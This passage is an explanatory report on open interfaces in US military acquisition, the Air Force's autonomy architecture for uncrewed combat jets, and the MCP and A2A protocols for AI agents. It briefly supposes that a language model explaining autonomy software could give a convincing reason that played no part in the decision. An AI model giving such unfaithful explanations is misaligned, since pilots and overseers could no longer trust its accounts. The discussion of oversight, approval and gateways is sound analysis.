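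Some of the 14, however, had done little. For example, none of the three main planning documents for the Navy's new frigate identified the ship's major components. Only four programmes set out the minimum set of components in their requests for proposals. Some officials told GAO that they had recorded their decisions elsewhere, in briefing slides or engineering software, so a missing entry does not prove that nobody had considered the matter. But bidders and senior officials could not see those decisions in the documents meant for them. Staff working for the officials who approve these documents said they had little capacity to check this part and left it to subordinates.

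Two related missiles show how much the use of open interfaces depends on a programme's leadership. The Navy programme, which was extending the range of a missile that attacks radars, decided that a modular approach was not practicable because it lacked the money. Its officials could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force programme, which was adapting the same missile to fit inside the F-35, at first proposed repackaging the existing components. Its acquisition leadership refused, arguing that every later upgrade would mean adapting new parts to a proprietary design, and funded an open design instead. The Air Force expects this to add cost and time now and save more of both later, but GAO's report came too early to tell whether it will.

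The Air Force weapons office had also made the choice easier to put into practice. It requires all its new programmes to use one standard, the Weapon Open Systems Architecture, and supplies ready-made contract language and tools that check whether an interface accepts parts built to the standard. Air Force officials say companies have begun to include the standard in bids to the Navy without being asked.

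None of the 20 programmes had formally analysed the costs and benefits. Officials who rejected a modular approach mostly cited the cost of development, but GAO points out that operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost. Take an invented programme that costs $10 billion over its life, $3 billion to acquire and $7 billion to operate. If modularity adds 5% to the acquisition cost, the extra is $150 million, and the break-even saving is:

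150 / 7,000 ≈ 2.1% of operating costs

Savings that arrive decades later are worth less than money spent today, so the true threshold would be somewhat higher, though still not demanding. But a manager with a fixed development budget considers only the $150 million. The Air Force first planned an open design for the B-52 bomber's modern radar, so that it could accept new technology through 2050 and beyond. After being ordered to reuse an existing radar, the programme estimated that opening it up would cost $40 million to $60 million and gave up the idea for most of the system.

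The evidence for the savings is also thin. The Pentagon showed GAO two analyses that supported them, a consultant's study for the Army that nobody had validated and an analysis from a graduate programme. Officials in the Pentagon's acquisition and engineering offices knew of no accepted method for estimating the benefits. GAO may well be right that programmes are missing long-term savings, but it could not show how large they are.

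### Verification, and the retreat from written policy

Under section 4401, a modular design qualifies only if someone verifies its interfaces, but the Pentagon has not specified when. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2023) found that more than half of the major programmes using a modular open approach reported no plan to verify it before production. Late verification is expensive because a connector that doesn't follow the standard can be corrected on a drawing during design, but after production starts it has to be corrected on every aircraft already built. GAO recommended that the Pentagon specify when programmes should finish verification. In July 2025 officials said the necessary updates would be ready by December 2026.

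Progress on GAO's 14 recommendations from 2025 has also been slow. By August 2026 GAO had closed three, all because an office had issued or updated a guidebook. The 11 still open include identifying the money and staff each military department needs. In June 2026 a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department was not working on a way to estimate the costs of a modular approach, and would concentrate on making the approach a core part of its requests to contractors.

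The same month, GAO learned that the department planned to "transition away from setting MOSA requirements in policy". The department's leaders would instead tell every programme that they expect it to use a modular open approach, and specialists would shape each one. The statute remains in force, and an acquisition strategy from November 2025 directs the new executives who oversee groups of programmes to use the approach as much as they can.

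Pressure from leadership led to open interfaces in the Air Force missile and in the Army's new long-range assault aircraft. The Army's senior aviation office had concluded that it could not afford its planned fleet without cheaper maintenance, so the Army made the quality of each bidder's modular design a criterion for awarding the contract. But an expectation may last only as long as the official who holds it, and auditors have less to check a programme against when the requirement is unwritten. The Navy missile was already subject to the law when its managers, who faced no comparable pressure from above, decided that the law did not apply in practice.

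### Translating instead of agreeing

If many programmes will not adopt a common standard, engineers can try to connect their systems by translating between them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed software tools called STITCHES to do this. The U.S. Code describes STITCHES as a programming language for "interface field transformations" with its own compiler. An engineer specifies how the fields of one system's messages correspond to those of another, and the compiler turns that description into a working translator. Section 804 allows contractors to use STITCHES, or an equivalent, for the mapping they have to deliver.

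The usual argument for a common standard is a matter of counting. If 20 systems all use different interfaces and every pair needs its own link, the number of links is:

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

With a common standard, 20 systems need 20 adapters, one each. Adding a twenty-first system then takes one more adapter, whereas linking it directly to every other system would take 20 new links. Similarly, connecting ten AI agents directly to thirty tools takes 300 connections, while a shared protocol takes 40 adapters.

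The count slightly overstates the standard's advantage, because not every pair of systems needs to communicate. If only 15 of the 190 pairs do, writing 15 translators is cheaper than writing 20 adapters, and nobody has to spend years negotiating the standard first.

Chaining translators cuts the number needed much further. If one translator links systems A and B and another links B and C, software can connect A to C through both, without anyone writing a new one. Each new system then needs a link to only one system already in the network, so 20 systems need 19 translators, one fewer than the 20 adapters a common standard would need. Section 804 requires a mapping of this form, which relates each new interface to something already in the repositories.

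The saving comes at the expense of the messages. If the 20 systems form a line, a message from one end to the other passes through 19 translations. Suppose each translation preserves the meaning of 99% of messages, and that errors occur independently:

0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83

About one message in six would arrive with the wrong meaning. Engineers can shorten the chains by linking every system to a central one, so no message needs more than two translations. But the central system's interface then becomes the common standard, even though no committee agreed to it.

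Chains can also lose information permanently. For example, a radar may report a target's position with an estimate of how accurate that position is, and a missile may need both. If the message passes through a command system that has no field for accuracy, the estimate is lost, although a direct translator would have kept it. A compiler can save time by merging several conversions into one step, but it cannot recover what the middle format cannot express. Chains are therefore practical where little is at stake, with direct links added where a lost field could matter.

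Translation also does not remove the need to know what each side's data means. An engineer who confuses the two kinds of height in the earlier radar example will write a translator that runs without errors but gives wrong answers. A standards committee settles such questions once for everyone, whereas with translators, whoever writes each mapping has to get them right using the documentation that section 804 requires.

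In section 804, Congress gave the Pentagon a year to test translation in at least three demonstrations, in which STITCHES or an equivalent would link previously incompatible sensors, command systems and weapons from several services on tight schedules and budgets. The Pentagon also had to assess whether translation slowed communication substantially, and whether it removed the need to "develop, impose, and maintain strict adherence to" common standards. A successful demonstration is good evidence that engineers can connect chosen systems quickly, but much weaker evidence that strict standards have become unnecessary, because the participants know beforehand which systems they will connect. The scripted tests of Link 16 had a similar weakness.

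## Has this been done for machines that make their own decisions?

The US Air Force is now putting software that decides how to fight behind open interfaces, as American programmes have already done with radars, engines and missile parts. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. A fighter pilot gives a broad instruction, such as to patrol an area, and software on the uncrewed jet works out how to do it. The Air Force wants more than 150 of the jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

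The Air Force buys this software separately from the aircraft, which is possible because of an interface called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). A reference architecture is a published division of a system into parts, with the interfaces between them. The Air Force owns A-GRA and made it public in July 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*. Over the previous two decades, separate offices and industry groups had produced dozens of open standards while having little contact with each other, according to slides by the U.S. Air Force (2024).

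### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

A-GRA separates flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, the software that decides what the aircraft should do. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the jets, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*.

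In the slides of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy, a software firm supplies the mission autonomy, and the maker integrates the two. The software firm therefore depends on the aircraft maker to integrate its product, and that maker may be a competitor, since General Atomics and Anduril, the two companies now building the jets, also sell mission software.

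On a patrol, the mission software would combine the pilot's instruction with reports from the aircraft's sensors and choose a route. It would then send the flight software a heading, speed and altitude to fly. The flight software would move the control surfaces and report back the aircraft's position and condition.

For its messages, the Air Force's autonomy architecture draws on the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), a much broader standard that also serves ships and satellites. The U.S. Air Force's *open-arsenal/uci* (2026) contains the full text of version 2.5, which defines messages that give commands, messages that describe the situation, and the patterns in which systems exchange them. The standard therefore covers what messages mean and some of how systems behave over a sequence of messages, but not how the systems are built internally.

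UCI also leaves some of the outermost level open. It does not prescribe how to encode a message or which network carries it, and each programme can adopt just the messages it needs. Two programmes could both follow UCI and still be unable to read each other's messages until an engineer converted the encoding, or one might have left out a message the other relied on.

The U.S. Air Force acknowledges these limits in a related standard, Open Mission Systems. In its *OAM Brochure*, it tells suppliers that they need to disclose only their products' external interfaces and the resources the products need, not how they work inside. It also says that the standard offers "Plug and Talk" but does not guarantee "Plug and Play", and that engineers still have to make the whole system work.

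### Keeping mission software away from the flight controls

The main reason for separating flight software from mission software is airworthiness, the official judgement that an aircraft is safe to fly. If mission software could alter the flight controls, every change of tactics might reopen the safety review. Separating them lets reviewers approve the flight software and allow the mission software to change more often.

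The Air Force's claims about this benefit have grown stronger. In its 2025 slides, it said that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect of new software on airworthiness. By July 2026, in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, it was promising updates "without impacting airworthiness". The stronger claim holds only if the flight software can safely handle any request from the mission software, including requests that no sensible pilot would make.

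Part of the answer is to limit the commands. David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, told Aviation Week that his company's jet has layers of protection that limit every command and adjust the limits for speed. If the mission software commands a turn that would overstress the wings, the flight software can keep the jet from turning that tightly. This check doesn't depend on the reason for the turn, just as a gateway can block an AI agent's payment above a fixed amount regardless of what the agent was buying.

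Such limits protect the aircraft much better than they protect anyone near it. A gentle turn, well within the wings' strength, can still put the jet in the path of a crewed fighter. The flight software could catch this only if it also had the fighter's position and a rule for avoiding it. Adding a rule about which targets to attack would give it even more of the mission software's job.

### What flew in February 2026

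On 12 February 2026 the Air Force announced that it had used A-GRA to put two firms' mission software on two other firms' aircraft. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick was put on the General Atomics YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind on Anduril's YFQ-44A.

Sidekick flew first. An operator activated it from a ground station and sent it mission commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours, according to the company's account in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). The flight is good evidence that an outside firm's software could exchange data reliably with a General Atomics jet, but weaker evidence about how well the software makes decisions, because a person supplied the commands. A Collins manager told FlightGlobal later that month that the company was concentrating on "aviating and navigating" before moving to tactics.

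The announcement also implied more progress with Hivemind than had been made. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* said both software firms had started semi-autonomous flight testing with their partners, but Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported that Shield AI and Anduril had not yet flown together.

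They did so within two weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* gives Anduril's description of one of these flights, on 24 February. The YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of planned tests. Anduril then switched to its own mission software, Lattice, which completed the same tests before the aircraft returned to land.

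Changing the software in the air is a demanding test of the interface, since the aircraft has to hand over control without losing stability. The flight was a weaker test of whether the interface works with software developed independently of the aircraft's maker, because Anduril built the aircraft, worked with Shield AI for several months to integrate Hivemind, and wrote the second program itself. Both programs also flew tests that the engineers had chosen beforehand. The flight showed that two prepared products could share one aircraft, but not how a compliant product that Anduril had never seen would behave.

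The Air Force had not flown every pairing of software and aircraft. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his company had to be able to fly both jets in simulation, but that the Air Force had paired it only with Anduril for real flights because time was short. Shield AI's software, Hivemind, had also flown an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page nevertheless credits both Sidekick and Hivemind with flying both prototypes.

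According to the same page, software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". A similar figure from 2025 was for a smaller change. Col. John Dayton said that replacing a human-machine interface, through which a person controls the system, had once taken four months and now took under five hours in the laboratory (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). Bradley estimated that putting Hivemind on a new type of aircraft would take weeks. The estimates of hours and weeks may both be right, because the first integration takes much longer than later swaps between products that engineers have already integrated.

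### The April crash

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A safety review traced the accident to the autopilot, which had miscalculated for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

The autopilot belongs to the flight software, the part whose construction A-GRA leaves to the aircraft's maker. General Atomics had long experience with its standard autopilot, which had flown 9.3 million hours on slower drones. For the new jet it had written a different one that could handle hard manoeuvres. In Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, Alexander put the new autopilot's record at about 43 flights. Even if none of the 43 had ended in a crash, the same statistical rule that applied to fuzes would have let a tester rule out only crash rates above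 about 7%, with 95% confidence:

3 / 43 ≈ 0.07

Checking the messages between mission and flight software would probably not have found the fault, because the review placed it in the autopilot's own calculation. The response was traditional aviation safety work. The Air Force grounded the type for about six weeks and reviewed the accident jointly with the company, and technical authorities had to endorse the corrected software before the jet flew again. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, defended the pace of testing in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, saying it was better to accept risk in tests than later in operations.

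The separation did help in one respect. Anduril's aircraft, which has its own flight software, kept flying during the pause, and an exercise that week went ahead using it.

### From contracts to missiles

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production. It chose them because their makers could meet its schedule, cost limits and performance requirements, Helfrich said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). For the software, it signed six-year agreements with six firms, all conditional on continuous compliance with A-GRA, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

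Complying with the standard only qualifies a firm to compete. The Air Force is paying Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to develop their software for six months. It will then keep one or two of them for another six months, a decision due around mid-December 2026, and it plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. Even the winner will receive its full licence fee only if the people who use the software judge that it performs well, which makes the fee a kind of performance requirement. The Air Force can also buy from any of the other firms during the six years, and it plans a large comparison flight after three years.

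The test flights have become more like combat. Anduril's jet fired an air-to-air missile in July. In October an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one of Anduril's aircraft in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). By 10 November Hivemind had flown several of the uncrewed jets in formation and used tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

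The General Atomics jet fired its first missile the same month. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that both shots were fired at digital targets in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. Both types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December, though the Air Force has promised only limited details about it. A missile launch tests the weapon, the aircraft and the mission software together, so a success does not show how much the interface contributed.

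### An earlier interface for controlling drones

NATO had already standardised the control of uncrewed aircraft, though it began with drones that made few decisions of their own. STANAG 4586 lets a control station from one country work with a drone from another. It defines five levels of interoperability, each giving the station more authority. At level 1, a unit receives the drone's data second-hand, and at level 2 it receives them directly from the aircraft. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 adds control of the flight, except for launch and recovery, which level 5 includes.

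These levels specify what it means for a drone and a station to "work together", which could otherwise be anything from watching the drone's video to landing it. They also let a commander give an ally control of the camera without control of the aircraft.

STANAG 4586 handles differences between drones through a vehicle-specific module, software usually supplied by the drone's maker that translates the standard messages into whatever the aircraft uses internally. The standard also reserves message numbers for private use, so that makers can offer functions the committee never considered. For instance, a maker can define a private message for a drone's unusual way of recovering from a lost engine. A foreign station that does not know that message cannot trigger the recovery, even if it follows the standard fully.

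STANAG 4586 covers how a drone is controlled, and a separate NATO agreement, STANAG 4671, covers whether it is safe to fly. Exchanging every message correctly with a control station therefore doesn't show that the aircraft's wings or engine meet the safety rules.

### Sensors that draw their own conclusions

SAPIENT, which the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory developed, is closer to A-GRA in that its components make judgements. A SAPIENT camera decides whether an object is a person, a bird or a drone, and sends a short report with the object's position, its classification and a level of confidence, so it does not have to stream video to an operator. A central program combines the reports from many sensors and can assign them tasks, such as watching a particular area. Each sensor first registers and declares what it can do, and it can reject a task. The British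 Standards Institution has published the interface as BSI Flex 335, and the Ministry of Defence has adopted it for systems that detect and counter drones.

Sending conclusions saves communications capacity and lets makers keep their recognition software secret, but the central program then has to rely on conclusions it cannot check. Suppose two cameras both follow the standard, and each reports 100 objects as drones, all with 90% confidence. Their reports look identical, but if the first camera is well calibrated and the second is overconfident, about 90 of the first camera's objects will be drones and perhaps only 60 of the second's.

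A buyer can find the difference without opening either camera, by flying known drones and birds past both and counting the mistakes. The buyer would have to repeat this test of the product's performance whenever the maker changed the recognition software. The test would also have to cover the conditions in which the cameras will work, since a model that does well over a dry airfield may do badly in fog.

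### What persuades pilots to trust a swapped component

No Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight tested whether following the interface made software trustworthy. For each flight, engineers had integrated a known product with a particular aircraft, and the Air Force's test organisation oversaw the programme. Jensen's unit treats mission software like a student pilot. The software must show that it can stay in its assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft before it moves on to harder tasks.

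Officers at a symposium in February said that trust comes from repetition (Cantwell, 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). Pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, and asked for less after they had watched the software behave properly many times, often in simulators. The officers added that everyone sharing the airspace has to trust the uncrewed jet, including crews who have never practised with it. A pilot who has learned how one program behaves may also have to start again with another. Jensen noted that the competing products are neither the same nor completely equal, although all follow A-GRA.

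He would like to question the software after a flight, using a large language model that explains what the software did and why. This would help pilots only if the explanation matched how the software made the decision. A language model can give a convincing reason that played no part in the decision, and nothing in a message standard would reveal this.

The hardest demand on testing may come from the speed of updates. Jensen hopes to fly, criticise the software and have an improved version the next day. Six software firms and two aircraft make 12 pairings, which the Air Force could test one by one. But up to six more designs could move ahead in the next round of the programme, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman*. If all six entered service and every firm updated its software only once a month, the number of new combinations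 each year would be:

6 × 8 × 12 = 576

Separating the flight software may spare the Air Force a new airworthiness review for each change to the other software, but someone still has to find out whether the change affected how the jet behaves next to a crewed fighter.

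## What do the protocols for AI agents fix, and what do they leave open?

The Air Force chose the companies whose software it put on its uncrewed jets, and engineers integrated each pairing of software and jet before it flew. MCP and A2A have to connect products whose makers may never have dealt with each other. A2A Protocol's *What is A2A?* gives the example of an assistant that plans a trip by dividing the work among separate agents for flights, hotels, currency and tours.

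Booking one flight from such a trip uses both protocols. A customer tells a software travel agent to "book one seat from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 March, under €300, with a bag". The travel agent delegates the booking to an airline's agent over A2A. The airline's agent charges the customer's card by calling a payment company's tool over MCP.

The current revision of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. The announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists 1.0.0 as the latest release. In *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts A2A, describes version 1.0 as the first stable specification.

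The booking needs the following messages, in roughly this order. The last column contains invented values.

| Message | Main fields | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card (A2A) | name, description, version, interfaces, capabilities, skills | one skill: "Books flights on our network" |
| Request (A2A) | message ID, role, parts | the customer's sentence, as text |
| Task (A2A) | task ID, context ID, state, history, artifacts | "input required", with a question about the passenger's name |
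| Tool list (MCP) | name, description, input schema | a card-charging tool that takes an amount, a currency and a booking reference |
| Tool call (MCP) | request ID, tool name, arguments | 27900, EUR, K7PX2 |
| Tool result (MCP) | request ID, result type, content, error flag | "complete", with a receipt number |
| Finished task (A2A) | task ID, state, artifacts | "completed", with the ticket as a file |

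### Delegating the booking over A2A

The travel agent starts with the Agent Card, a file that the airline publishes at a standard address on its website. Each skill on the card needs an identifier, a name, a description and tags, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. Details of the company behind the agent, the agent's security schemes and a digital signature are optional. The travel agent's model may have to decide whether a skill suits the job from little more than a sentence such as "Books flights on our network".

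Many published cards fail even on format. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), one analyst's survey, found that a compliant client can read the cards of only ten of the 65 organisations that publish one. Some of the other cards may be written for an older version of A2A. Version 1.0 replaced the card's single address with an ordered list of interfaces, according to a comparison of A2A versions by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP.

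A2A lets the airline's agent choose whether to reply to the request with a plain message or create a task. Only the airline's side can issue a task ID. A context ID groups related tasks, so the travel agent can return next week and ask for a different seat as part of the same conversation.

A task starts as "submitted" and then moves to "working". It can pause if the airline's agent needs more information or the client has to authenticate itself. It ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected", after which the airline's agent must refuse further messages about it. The travel agent can ask for a cancellation at any time, but the A2A Protocol specification does not guarantee success, and its general cancellation rules do not cover refunds.

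Companies can add what the core protocol lacks through extensions. An agent lists the extensions it supports on its card, and a client names the ones it wants with each request. An airline could define an extension with separate fields for the maximum total price, the currency and the type of baggage. If the airline marks the extension as required, its agent must return an error to any client that does not declare support. A travel agent whose developers have never seen the extension can then follow A2A fully and still be unable to book. The private messages in NATO's drone standard are a similar feature with a similar drawback.

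### Paying through MCP

In MCP, the airline's software is the client, and the payment company runs a server that offers tools. Until July 2026, the two sides opened each connection with a handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the handshake's removal among the main changes. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities instead, and any copy of the server can answer it.

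The client first asks for a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires each tool to have a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, a machine-readable definition of the arguments the tool accepts. The airline's model reads the list, decides whether to call a tool and fills in the arguments. The software around the model sends the call and returns the result.

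A call can fail in two ways. If it names a tool that does not exist, or the request is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If the tool cannot do the job, the server returns a normal result with an error flag and an explanation that the model can use to try again. For example, the payment tool might reply that it cannot charge more than €250 at once. MCP does not determine whether the model then asks someone at the airline what to do, splits the €279 into two charges, or does something else.

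A server can also reply that it needs more input before acting, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. The database company Supabase welcomed this in the Model Context Protocol announcement because its tools can now ask a user to confirm a query that would delete data.

For access control, MCP uses OAuth, a widely used system for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. The airline's software sends a request without credentials, and the payment server refuses it and directs the software to an authorization server. Somebody with authority over the account approves the access there, usually in a browser. The authorization server then issues a token, a string of characters that the airline's software must attach to every later request.

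Each token is for one server and covers specific permissions, in this case charging cards. If the permissions are too narrow, the payment server should refuse the request and list the missing ones, and the client can apply for a new token. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the payment server still has to check each token and apply its own policy. Neither protocol has a standard field for carrying the customer's €300 limit from the A2A request to the token, so the airline's agent has to keep track of the limit itself.

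### Sorting the rules by level

Both protocols are strictest about format. Every MCP request needs an ID, and the response has to repeat it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject a request that lacks the protocol version. A2A defines its data objects in a single authoritative file, from which developers generate the rest. But it allows several encodings, and an agent need not offer them all. The example agent that specification.website runs accepts only one, so a client that uses a different one cannot communicate with it, even if both follow the standard.

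The protocols define much less about what the data means. In one of MCP's own examples, a weather tool's schema defines the temperature as a number, and the description reads "Temperature in celsius". Another example in the same document reports 72°F. A server that put 72 in the Celsius field would still pass the schema check. A schema can restrict values by setting a maximum or listing the permitted currencies, but the unit itself is still defined only in prose.

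A2A defines what its task states mean for the conversation, but not what they mean for the customer. The travel agent can tell from the status "completed" that the task is over, but not whether the airline's agent has held the seat or issued the ticket.

A2A has more rules about behaviour than MCP. For example, agents must deliver updates in the order they occurred and must reject a message whose task and context IDs do not match. But the A2A Protocol specification contradicts itself on whether sending a message should wait for the task to finish or pause. Its description of the operation requires it to "return immediately" with a task or a reply, while a later passage requires it, by default, not to return until the task has ended or paused.

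That conflict could leave a customer paying for two seats. Suppose the travel agent's developer followed the first passage and made it give up after ten seconds, while the airline's developer followed the second and built an agent that takes a minute to issue a ticket. The travel agent sends the request again, and the airline's agent may book a second seat, because A2A allows agents to recognise a duplicate by its message ID but does not require them to. The Link 16 check-in rule failed in much the same way, although that rule was vague on purpose and the conflict in A2A looks like an accident.

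MCP has a similar gap. If the connection breaks during a call, the client has to resend it as a new request with a new ID, so a payment server cannot use the ID to tell a repeat from a second purchase. The tool's designer can prevent double charges by making the tool charge only once per booking reference, but the protocol does not require this.

MCP also has no way to require that an agent reserve a seat before charging for it. The server must treat each request independently. A tool that works in several steps, such as a shopping basket, returns a reference that the model passes back on the next call. The MCP guidance recommends that the tool's description, which the model can read, state how long a basket lasts. Rules about the order of calls therefore depend on checks that the tool's designer adds, or on text that the model may not follow.

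MCP and A2A both leave internal design mostly unspecified. A2A does so deliberately, so that agents can cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". In the Agentic AI Foundation's summary, a client gets a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through. However, a few of MCP's rules do cover internal design. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients and servers to store tokens securely, which neither side can check from the other's messages.

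### Which security duties are binding

Both specifications use "must", "should" and "may" in a fixed sense. Anyone who claims to follow the standard has to do what it marks "must", and can depart from a "should" only for a good reason. The main security duties fall out like this:

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Servers validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. If they use tokens, they accept only those issued for them and never pass them on. | Servers reject missing or invalid credentials, validate inputs and list only the tasks a client may see. |
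| Should | Clients ask users to confirm sensitive operations, show them the inputs first, check results before the model reads them and keep a log. | Servers tell a rejected client which kind of authentication they need. |
| Optional or left to implementers | Using authorization at all, how the authorization server works inside, and how users see and approve calls. | Security schemes and a signature on the Agent Card. |

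MCP's strictest requirements concern servers and tokens, while its measures for keeping a person in control are only recommendations. There "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, but the airline's software could charge a card without anyone seeing the request, and its maker could still claim to follow MCP.

A draft introduction on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) site has stricter wording, saying that applications containing a model "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". This "must" is not binding, however, because it is in lower case and the draft gives the word binding force "when, and only when" it appears in capitals. The draft also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

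There is a reasonable case for leaving approval as a "should". An agent that processes refunds overnight has nobody to ask, and people who have to approve every call may soon stop reading the requests. But this means the payment company cannot infer from a client's compliance with MCP that a person agreed to the charge.

A Model Context Protocol server cannot infer much about who is calling unless it uses authorization. Clients should give their name and version with each request, but the protocol does not verify these details, and its specification advises against relying on them for security decisions.

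### A message that the receiver has to interpret

A Link 16 message that reports an aircraft's position has fixed fields for the numbers, and engineers decided in advance what the receiving software would do with them. An A2A message can be a single sentence. The airline's model interprets it on arrival, and another airline's model may interpret it differently. A2A therefore does not have to define flights, fares, bags or anything else that agents might discuss, which is a large part of why the A2A Protocol specification fits in about 3,600 lines, while the Link 16 standard needs more than 14,000 pages.

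The customer's request is ambiguous in at least three ways. "Book" could mean hold or buy, "under €300" could cover the fare or the whole price, and "a bag" could be a cabin bag or a suitcase. One airline's agent might buy a €280 fare and add €40 for a suitcase. Another might treat €300 as the limit for everything and buy a €250 fare that includes only a cabin bag. Both agents would exchange valid messages and complete the task, but the customer would pay €320 with the first.

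Suppose that for each ambiguity an agent chooses the more common reading 90% of the time, and that two agents choose independently. They agree on one ambiguity if both take the common reading or both take the rarer one, so the chance that they agree on all three is:

(0.9² + 0.1²)³ = 0.82³ ≈ 0.55

The two agents would understand the request differently almost half the time. Real agents would probably agree more often, since developers train their models on much of the same text and many agents use the same model. But an agent can also read the same sentence differently on two occasions, unlike a radio's decoding software.

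A2A offers two ways to reduce the problem. The travel agent can send structured data instead of text, with a field for the total price and another for the type of bag. This is closer to Link 16 and, like Link 16, requires both sides to agree on the fields beforehand. The airline's agent can also pause the task and ask what the customer meant. A model can do this for ambiguities that no committee foresaw, which is an advantage over a fixed message format. However, A2A does not require an agent to ask, and an agent that is confident in the wrong reading has no reason to.

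Free text also lets customers ask for things that no form includes. A passenger with a leg in plaster can ask for a seat with room to stretch it out, and the airline's model may find one even if nobody has defined a field for plaster casts.

### FIPA's attempt to standardise meaning

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an industry body founded in 1996, published a language for software agents in 1997. The language had about twenty types of message, including inform, request, agree and refuse. Senders could also name an ontology, a shared vocabulary defining terms such as "fare".

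FIPA defined each type of message in formal logic, by what the sender believes and what it wants to achieve. Leaving out a clause about uncertainty, agent s may inform agent r of a statement p only if:

B_s(p) ∧ ¬B_s(B_r(p) ∨ B_r(¬p))

B_s(p) means that the sender, s, believes p. The sender must therefore believe p, and must not think that the receiver, r, already has a view on whether p is true. The message is meant to lead r to believe p as well.

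Under this definition, an airline's agent breaks the standard if it reports that a seat is booked while believing that the booking failed, even though its message is identical to an honest one. The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued in the magazine IEEE Computer in 1998 that such definitions assume access to agents' minds, which nobody has when different companies build the agents. The same year, Michael Wooldridge, another computer scientist, raised the related objection that testing whether a program conforms would require working out from the program what it believes, which nobody knew how to do for programs in general.

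Despite this objection, the definitions are still useful, because a developer who wants to build an honest agent can follow them without being tested. FIPA also specified sequences of messages, which an outsider can check. For example, an agent that receives a request either refuses it or agrees to it and later reports success or failure. A2A's task states follow much the same pattern but include nothing about beliefs. Language models would make FIPA's definitions even harder to test. Some agents of the 1990s stored their beliefs as a list that an engineer could read, whereas any beliefs a language model has are spread across billions of numbers.

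Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. "The seat is booked" would then commit the airline to carrying the passenger, whatever its agent believed. The customer could check the claim against the airline's reservation record. An A2A extension could define "completed" this way for bookings, though airlines and travel companies would first have to agree on what an airline owes a passenger once a booking is completed.

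## Which requirements can be enforced without looking inside?

Nobody could test FIPA's definitions because they concerned what an agent believed. But most rules a company wants to impose on somebody else's agent concern what the agent does, and the interface is a good place to enforce them. When an airline's agent asks a payment company to charge a card, a gateway in front of the payment tool can refuse any request above €300. The gateway works the same way whether a language model, an ordinary program or a clerk wrote the request, so the payment company doesn't need the sender's code or its maker's cooperation.

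In one respect a gateway does better than NATO's yearly sampling of ammunition, because it checks every message before it takes effect, even if the agent's maker replaces the model overnight. If a gateway could enforce every important requirement this way, agents would not need a design standard.

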